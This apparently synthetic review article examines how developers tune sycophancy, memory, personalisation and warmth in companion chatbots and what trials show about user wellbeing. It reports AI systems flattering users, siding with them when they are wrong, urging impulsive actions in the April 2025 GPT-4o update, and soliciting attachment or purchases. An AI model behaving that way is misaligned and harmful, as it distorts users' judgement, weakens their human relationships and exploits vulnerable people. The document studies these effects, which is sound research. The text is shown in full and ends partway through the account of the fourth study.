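# Design levers in companion chatbots: sycophancy, memory, personalisation and emotional expressiveness, and their effects on user wellbeing

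## Companion chatbots and the settings their developers control

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people use for company, emotional support or a relationship. Some companies sell products designed for this, in which the user picks a name, face and temperament for a character, then talks to it by text or voice as a friend, mentor or partner. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes these products from ordinary assistants by their empathetic replies, their lack of any task to finish and their makers' aim of supporting a long-term bond. The underlying technology is similar, since both run on large language models. Developers must decide how readily a chatbot agrees with the user, what it stores about past conversations, how far it adapts to each person and how much feeling it shows.

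Developers of general assistants make the same decisions, and many people find company in these assistants without having looked for it. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Others start with a companion app and later use other tools as well. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios, 2026) profiles a woman who met her chatbot "husband" on Replika in 2021 and now also talks to him through other AI tools.

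The reasons people give for using chatbot characters are a poor guide to how they use them. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a site where users create chatbot characters and talk to ones made by others. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. That last figure probably overstates companionship use, because it includes romantic role-play that some users may treat purely as fiction.

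It makes sense to define a companion chatbot by how people use it, but users bond more strongly with some chatbots than with others. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about.

### Who uses them, and which products

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, before they were enrolled in a trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT was used by 68%, and AI designed for companionship by 5%, though the wording leaves unclear whether these are shares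 of all respondents or only of the 33%. Younger people were more likely to have used AI for these purposes, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others.

Reported use is far higher among American teenagers, partly because the survey question was looser. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, which De Freitas summarises, 72% had used an AI companion at least once by spring 2025, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. Only a third used them for social interaction, which included conversation practice and role-play as well as friendship and romance, so the 72% figure overstates how many teenagers look to these systems for company. About a third had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

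User counts for individual products warrant more caution. De Freitas lists over 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for the app Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Replika advertises more than 42 million. The two Replika figures may differ because one counts everyone who ever signed up and the other only those who still use the app, but neither source defines a user.

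Luka, Inc. launched Replika in 2017 and in 2026 released Replika 2.0, which it calls the first full rebuild in the product's history, with video calls, lifelike avatars and a new memory system. In *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life*, its chief executive, Klochko (2026), promises a companion that follows up on earlier conversations and nudges users to contact the people in their lives. He also says that research at Stanford and Harvard found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection, but this is marketing, and the evidence is much more mixed.

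Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and parents later accused its chatbots of drawing minors into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Earlier in 2026 it settled a group of lawsuits, some of them over deaths, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in Futurism. It filed for bankruptcy in October. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the auction for the brand, the apps and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete them at the end of that month.

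The sale of the platform includes adult users' accounts and chat histories, so that they can keep talking to the same characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that, before the auction, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which by their count covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The company now says that no account belonging to a user under 18 will transfer.

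### The four settings

A setting here is a property of the chatbot's behaviour that its developer can turn up or down through training, written instructions or changes to the model's internal workings. One example can illustrate all four settings. Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. I'm never speaking to her again." With every setting low, the chatbot might reply, "That is disappointing. It may help to ask her what happened before you decide."

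If a developer increases only sycophancy, the reply becomes, "You are right to cut her off. You are an excellent judge of people." Sycophancy means affirming the user's views, actions or self-image whether or not this is warranted. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since support for a break might be sound advice if the sister had a long record of cruelty and the user had described it. A sycophantic system would give its support regardless. This makes sycophancy difficult to measure in personal matters, because a researcher first needs a standard for what response was warranted and usually has only one side of the quarrel.

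Emotional expressiveness is the amount of warmth, feeling and personality that the chatbot shows in its words or voice. With only this setting raised, the user might read: "Oh, that really stings, and on your birthday of all days! I'm so sorry. Could you ask her what happened before you decide?" The advice has not moved. A developer can go further and have the chatbot add, "I've been thinking about you all day, and I would never forget your birthday." That is relationship-seeking, behaviour that invites a bond. Kirk and colleagues include in it simulated emotion, humour, claims to have lived through things, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. It can start early. Claire Boine, a law researcher, signed up to Replika to see what it was like and within two minutes had a message reading "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?", as she recalls in Scientific American's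 *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*

With memory switched on, the plain reply includes a fact from an earlier conversation: "That is disappointing. You mentioned in March that she had started night shifts and was losing track of the days. It may help to ask her what happened before you decide." Memory involves storing information about a user and using it in later conversations, and a company can do the first without the second. The states' objection to the Character.AI sale was about stored conversations, whether or not any chatbot mentions them again.

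Personalisation means changing the chatbot's behaviour to suit a particular user's traits, views or choices. If this user had picked a blunt character who keeps things short, the reply might be "Ask her why. Then decide." The chatbot could adapt in this way from the choice of character alone, without using any earlier conversation.

People, including some researchers, often treat memory and personalisation as the same thing. Personalisation can use information from memory, but it can also use the user's choice from a menu of characters, a sign-up questionnaire or the way the user has written in the last five minutes. A chatbot can also remember that a user's sister works night shifts and otherwise treat that user exactly as it treats everyone else. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants in their trial a model with access to earlier chats and called this personalisation, but they were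 varying memory. Companion apps also let users write a backstory that gives the character "memories" of its own, such as a family or a history of anxiety. These belong under personalisation because they are part of the character the user has chosen.

Sycophancy and warmth are harder to separate because they usually occur together in friendly conversation. Sycophancy concerns what a reply endorses, while warmth concerns how it sounds. The reply that praised the user's judgement of people was sycophantic but flat in tone, and the one that commiserated about the birthday was warm but still suggested hearing the sister out. The distinction is less clear when a reply addresses feelings. De Freitas describes AI companions as typically "validating", which he defines as tending to affirm a person's feelings or perspective, but affirming a feeling is different from affirming a perspective. A reply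 can acknowledge that being forgotten hurts without taking a view on who was at fault, whereas telling the user that her sister does not love her endorses a belief that may be false.

Commercial products rarely offer one of these qualities without the others. According to Scientific American, the apps show empathy by agreeing with users, recalling points from earlier conversations and asking questions. Users therefore experience three or four settings as a single impression of being cared for. They have some control over a companion's appearance, traits and voice, often for $10 to $20 a month, and Replika charges extra for the status of romantic partner. According to *What is Replika?*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, the character's mood depends on what the user says, how often they write and how many gifts they buy for it. Developers decide which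 options users get, and these leave out most of what matters, such as how often the chatbot disagrees.

### What researchers measure

Whether any of this is good for people depends on the outcome considered. Six outcomes recur in the research, and the table gives a common measure of each. Kirk and colleagues used all of these measures in their trial.

| Outcome | A common measure | What it covers |
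|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Ratings of how pleasant and how alert a person feels, just before and just after a conversation | Minutes |
| Loneliness | UCLA-8, eight questions on feeling isolated, left out or without company | How the person generally feels |
| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-4, two questions on each | The past two weeks |
| General wellbeing | WHO-5, five statements about good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest in life | The past two weeks |
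| Time with other people | Lubben-6, six questions on how many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in or could ask for help | Current contacts |
| Emotional dependence | Questions on sadness when conversations end and on reliance between them | Usually the past week |

Mood after one conversation and wellbeing a month later are different outcomes. De Freitas describes experiments, including his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred each day over a week of use but did not build up across sessions. A company could truthfully cite such data to say that its product reduces loneliness, even though users were no less lonely in any lasting sense by the end.

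The last two rows of the table are the weakest. The Lubben questions count the people in someone's life, not the hours spent with them, so someone could keep every friend on the list and still spend fewer evenings with them. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it, which is narrower than attachment. De Freitas argues that people form real attachments to companion chatbots, turning to them for comfort and missing them when they are gone, and that such attachment can do good. Dependence need not be pleasant. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting it (being driven to seek it again), and wanting can persist or grow while liking fades.

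Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes from surveys. Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, and found that people with fewer friends and relatives were more likely to use it that way. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the chatbot made its users unhappy or whether unhappy, isolated people sought out a chatbot. People who volunteer to answer questions about their companion are also an unusual group.

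A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, or to a chatbot and something else, so that the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference. The result depends on what is being compared. Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, compared new users of a companion app with people using a word-puzzle app, which bears on whether to have a companion at all. A trial that compares a warm chatbot with a cold one tests the effect of warmth, but not whether having a companion is better than having none.

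Trials usually report their results as an effect size (*d*), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

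## How developers turn each setting up or down

A developer can retrain a chatbot's model, adjust its internal workings as it runs, or change only the text that goes in and comes out. Retraining takes the most work and affects every conversation. Changing the text is much quicker, but users can often undo the effect by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

### Training on ratings

A language model is first trained to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages that turn such a model into ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model on good replies written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, OpenAI scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct,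 whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI does not list warmth or agreement among these signals, but the model can become more or less warm or agreeable when the company adds a signal or changes how much one counts.

Ratings favour warmth partly because of when people give them. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated each conversation as it ended. After the first conversation, they rated relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions deliberately made cool. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations therefore measures the appeal of warmth when it is greatest. Timing also favours agreement, because a user who is told she is right to cut off her sister can press the thumbs-up button long before she learns how the decision turned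 out.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies that raters preferred with the ones they rejected in three large collections of human ratings, and found a modest preference for agreement. In Anthropic's collection, for which paid workers picked the more helpful reply, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

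The results are more worrying for topics people discuss with companions. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Thumbs-up data from a companion's own users probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes, since both come from people judging replies to their own messages. Approval of warranted agreement could also mislead a model, because if users are usually right and raters usually prefer agreement, the model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings to test it.

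Developers also use language models to grade replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, towards each value and towards its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained towards the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

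The researchers had picked these 20 values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic replies. With 20 values picked at random, sycophancy rose in some cases and fell in others. A developer who asks for supportiveness can therefore raise sycophancy by accident, but the experiment does not show how often this happens in commercial training.

Training on ratings is imprecise, because the developer chooses what to reward and finds out only later what the model has learned. It also sets just a default, which users can change through instructions. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who told an ordinary copy of Llama, Meta's openly released model, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Its manner shifted by roughly four points on a ten-point scale.

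### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, more sycophantic with an update it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared within days. In it, the company said it had wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive but had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, dated 2 May, explained that OpenAI had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

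OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

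The update had passed most of its checks. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

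OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a practice it calls "vibe checks", and some of them warned that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured much the same approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to seek.

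Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block launches over personality problems even when user trials go well, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten replies

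A developer can also train the model on example replies. To make a chatbot warmer, the developer collects ordinary messages and rewrites the replies in a warmer tone. The reply to the message about the forgotten birthday would begin "Oh, that really stings" and then give the same advice as before. Training on many such examples adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it answers new messages in a similar way.

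The developer controls the wording of each example and can keep the advice fixed while changing the tone. But the model may learn more than the tone, and researchers have found that training for warmth can also increase sycophancy. Small adjustments are awkward, because making a chatbot slightly warmer takes new examples or another round of training. As with training on ratings, the method sets a default that users can shift by asking.

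### Steering vectors

Kirk and colleagues needed finer control, because they wanted to give people measured doses of relationship-seeking. They used a steering vector. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. The steering vector *v* is a list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

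The number λ sets the direction and strength of the change in the model's behaviour. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive value makes it seek a relationship, and a negative value makes it avoid one. Changing λ does not alter the model's weights.

To find *v*, the researchers needed pairs of replies that differed in this trait. They had three language models write conversations in both styles, ranging from factual questions to requests for emotional support. Another model graded the conversations for coherence, relevance and realism, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. They also split longer conversations at each turn, so that the vector would work in the middle of a conversation. This gave them 16,141 examples, and they set aside 245 of these for testing.

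Training then adjusts *v* until adding it favours the relationship-seeking reply and subtracting it favours the other. Let *R* be the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability with the vector in place and its probability without it. For each pair, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( *s*β [ *R*(seeking reply) − *R*(avoiding reply) ] )

The procedure adds or subtracts the vector at random, and *s* is +1 when it adds and −1 when it subtracts. The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When *s* is +1, the quantity shrinks as the seeking reply becomes more likely relative to the avoiding one, and when *s* is −1, it shrinks as the seeking reply becomes relatively less likely. Because training covers both directions, the same vector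 can make the model warmer or colder.

The team trained 32 vectors, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a range of layers, and tested them at many values of λ. Middle layers worked best. The team chose a vector at layer 31 of the larger model, which gave the best balance between a steady rise in the trait and little loss of coherence.

Those tests relied on automated scores, so Kirk and colleagues also ran a calibration study with 297 people. Participants read three conversations produced at different values of λ, then held one of their own at a random value between −1.5 and 1.5. They rated the chatbot on six scales of relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three scales of coherence. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ. Coherence showed no significant straight-line trend, though a drop at both extremes could be missed by testing only for such a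 trend. For the main trial, the researchers kept λ between −1 and 1, where the model's scores on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed close to normal.

In one comparison, steering raised relationship-seeking more than written instructions did. Increasing the steering strength, λ, by one unit raised it by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while an equivalent change in instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Steering was tested on a third model, so the differences may not be due to the method alone.

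The contrast was much larger when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner mid-conversation. The steered model moved by less than 0.25 points, while the models that relied on instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5. The researchers ran this test at λ = 1.5 and −1.5, stronger steering than anyone received in the main trial, so real participants may have had somewhat more influence over their chatbot.

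Steering requires access to a model's internals, which a company has for its own models and for openly released ones such as Llama, but usually not for a model it rents from another company. Steering can also change more than one trait, even when developers have fine control over its strength. This vector made Llama more sycophantic as well as warmer.

Researchers can also use the λ scale to compare other chatbots. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on the ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28. Training on short-term ratings could have caused this rise, as could deliberate decisions to make chatbots friendlier.

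### System prompts and a second model call

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises developers to set tone, style and level of detail in the system prompt. An instruction such as "take the user's side in every quarrel" would be enough to turn up sycophancy.

Developers often try changing the prompt first because it is quick. OpenAI did this in April 2025 while it prepared to restore the old model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely fixed the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. When Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, safety instructions in the prompt again improved how the model handled harm. A prompt change affects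 only the service that uses that prompt. Another company that builds a companion on the same model writes its own instructions and may leave out the safety instructions.

Outsiders cannot always check what a prompt contains. Anthropic publishes Claude's core prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that the published version leaves out the blocks the company adds for features such as memory.

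Researchers can also use prompts to create several versions of one chatbot for an experiment. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) needed sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o with the same tone. They created the sycophantic version with a single system prompt. For the challenging version, they inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

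The neutral version took an extra step, because language models already tend to agree with users. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instruction about taking sides. A second model call then removed any validating or affirming language. If the first reply to the birthday message read, "You are right to be furious. It may help to ask her what happened," the second call would delete the first sentence.

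This method should be harder for a user to override than a prompt alone. Pleading for reassurance may sway the first reply, but the second call can remove the reassurance. If the first reply never considers the sister's side, however, removing the praise will not add it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omitting relevant concerns as a form of sycophancy. The second call also adds cost and delay to every message.

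Ibrahim and colleagues designed the neutral chatbot to avoid explicit agreement or disagreement, so it withholds support even from a user who is plainly right. Comparing it with the sycophantic version therefore measures the effect of affirmation, whether or not the user deserved it. In their three-week study, they reduced this problem by choosing topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

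### Options offered to users

OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists seven base styles that users can choose from: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that the company added finer controls in December 2025. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth should make the tone more neutral without making replies shorter or less complete.

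None of these controls sets how readily ChatGPT agrees with users. The Candid style comes closest, since OpenAI describes it as giving honest feedback and pointing out risks, but it also changes several other things. OpenAI says that a saved memory asking for serious replies, or an instruction given during a conversation, can weaken or replace the chosen style.

The "More" and "Less" settings are relative to a default that the company can change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model with a "more natural conversational tone" and better use of what users had already told it. An update like this changes the chatbot even for people who never open the settings menu.

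Anthropic relies more on instructions that users write themselves. Its *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions, project-specific instructions, and styles. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that the company has since begun turning styles into skills, which users can apply by typing a command. A user can write "tell me when you think I am wrong" in the account-wide instructions, which addresses agreement more directly than a warmth menu does, but the model may not follow it consistently. Companion apps instead let users shape the character.

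Even a direct control over how much a chatbot agrees with users might not reduce sycophancy much. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, all unlabelled, and choose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that style options alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these choices have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, and people who had spent weeks with each version might choose differently.

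## Sycophancy: effects on judgement and on relationships with other people

People who prefer a sycophantic chatbot after three turns may still be worse off for using it. To test this, researchers have had people discuss a quarrel, a political issue or a practical decision with chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, then asked them what they think and intend to do. Most of these experiments consist of a single conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues also followed people for three weeks.

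### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. Across all the questions they tested, including general requests for advice, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

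A forum of strangers is a debatable standard. In a letter to Science, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines. The researchers reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that they wanted the judgement of people with no stake in the dispute, because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. A second baseline, from online crowdworkers, led to the same conclusion. The researchers leave open whether people close to the user would side with her more or less often. A best friend might back her over the forgotten birthday as readily as a chatbot would.

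The three experiments tested how such replies affect readers. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between those who received supportive replies and those who received disapproving ones.

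| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew too much about them for one conversation to change their views. Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

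Replies with the same content shifted people's judgement about as much whether they were warm and informal or machine-like, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. One likely reason for the effect is that the supportive replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. For example, a user who is told only that she is right to cut off her sister hears nothing that might make her question her own version of events.

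The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. In the live-chat experiment in their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation, and some of the difference may come from people softening after being criticised. It had no neutral version, and the researchers say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

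Ibrahim and colleagues later ran a single-conversation study of 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one rather than a disapproving one. The sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the disapproving chatbot accounted for part of it.

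The live chat was also limited to one kind of dispute. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and turned away 881, mostly or entirely because they could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four ambiguous, fairly low-stakes examples. Opinions about such conflicts should be easier to change than opinions about a violent marriage, for example.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure emotional dependence, although the paper's title includes the word "dependence". Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. These are signs that participants liked the chatbot and intended to return to it.

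### Political opinions and everyday decisions

Agreement can also harden opinions unrelated to the user's own conduct. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. It validated one group's views on gun control, challenged another's and, given no special instructions, discussed the subject with a third. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

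Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts are small, but they followed one brief chat on subjects where many people already hold firm views. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

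The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts separately from those of its validation. Some versions gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Supportive facts made attitudes more extreme than opposing facts did, but validation and disagreement without facts had indistinguishable effects. Validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts would therefore have a less enjoyable chatbot that still made people's attitudes more extreme.

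One-sided facts are hard for a user to spot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who could ask either whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to bring an affirming answer, and most users ask only one. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. People do notice a sycophantic manner, however. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic far above less sycophantic ones on a questionnaire about uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement (*d* = 2.32). Users may therefore recognise flattery but not suspect the advice that comes with it.

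None of this shows that people would judge better without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how much money to invest. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected it to drive those decisions apart. When the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share rose to 77%, and decisions were about as far apart as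 they were without a chatbot.

In this experiment, sycophancy did harm only by cancelling out the benefit of the information. On a question about tax or investment, even a slanted chatbot can mention something the user had not considered. It has much less to offer about why a sister forgot a birthday, because its only information about her comes from the user. The result may therefore not carry over to conversations with companion chatbots.

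Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points. In the choice test by Ibrahim and colleagues, a majority preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but both alternatives offered less affirmation than an ordinary chatbot. People may want about as much affirmation as ordinary chatbots already provide, which would explain both results. In the choice test, those who picked the challenging version were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

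### Feeling understood by a chatbot

The choice test was the last of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, which had 3,075 participants in total. The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They were more interested in how sycophancy affects the user's other relationships than in whether it distorts opinions, and they began by examining what people want from each source of advice.

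In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave. The table gives both results as effect sizes.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral |
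|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Sycophancy raised the chatbot's score on the kinds of support that people look for in friends and family, but not on the one kind that they wanted equally from the chatbot and from those people. The user with the forgotten birthday would feel cared for and sure of herself, but would have no better idea of how to deal with her sister.

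In the third study, each of 592 people named a person they would normally turn to, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger among people who had named a friend or relative than in the whole sample, which also included people who had named a romantic partner.

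Participants made these predictions minutes after a chat, and nobody in the study went on to have the conversation. A friend might be easier to talk to than they expected. The effect is also small (*d* = 0.18), and a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if sycophancy had no effect (*p* = 0.03). The result would be weak evidence on its own, and it matters mainly because it gave the researchers a reason to look for changes over a longer period.

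### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so any change over the three weeks came from the users.

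The sycophantic chatbot was consistently the most pleasant to use. People felt more understood by it, felt better after talking to it, and were more inclined to follow its advice, which is a concern because that advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others. The sense of being understood grew slightly over the three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral versions, and faster with the sycophantic one, but the improvement in mood did not grow.

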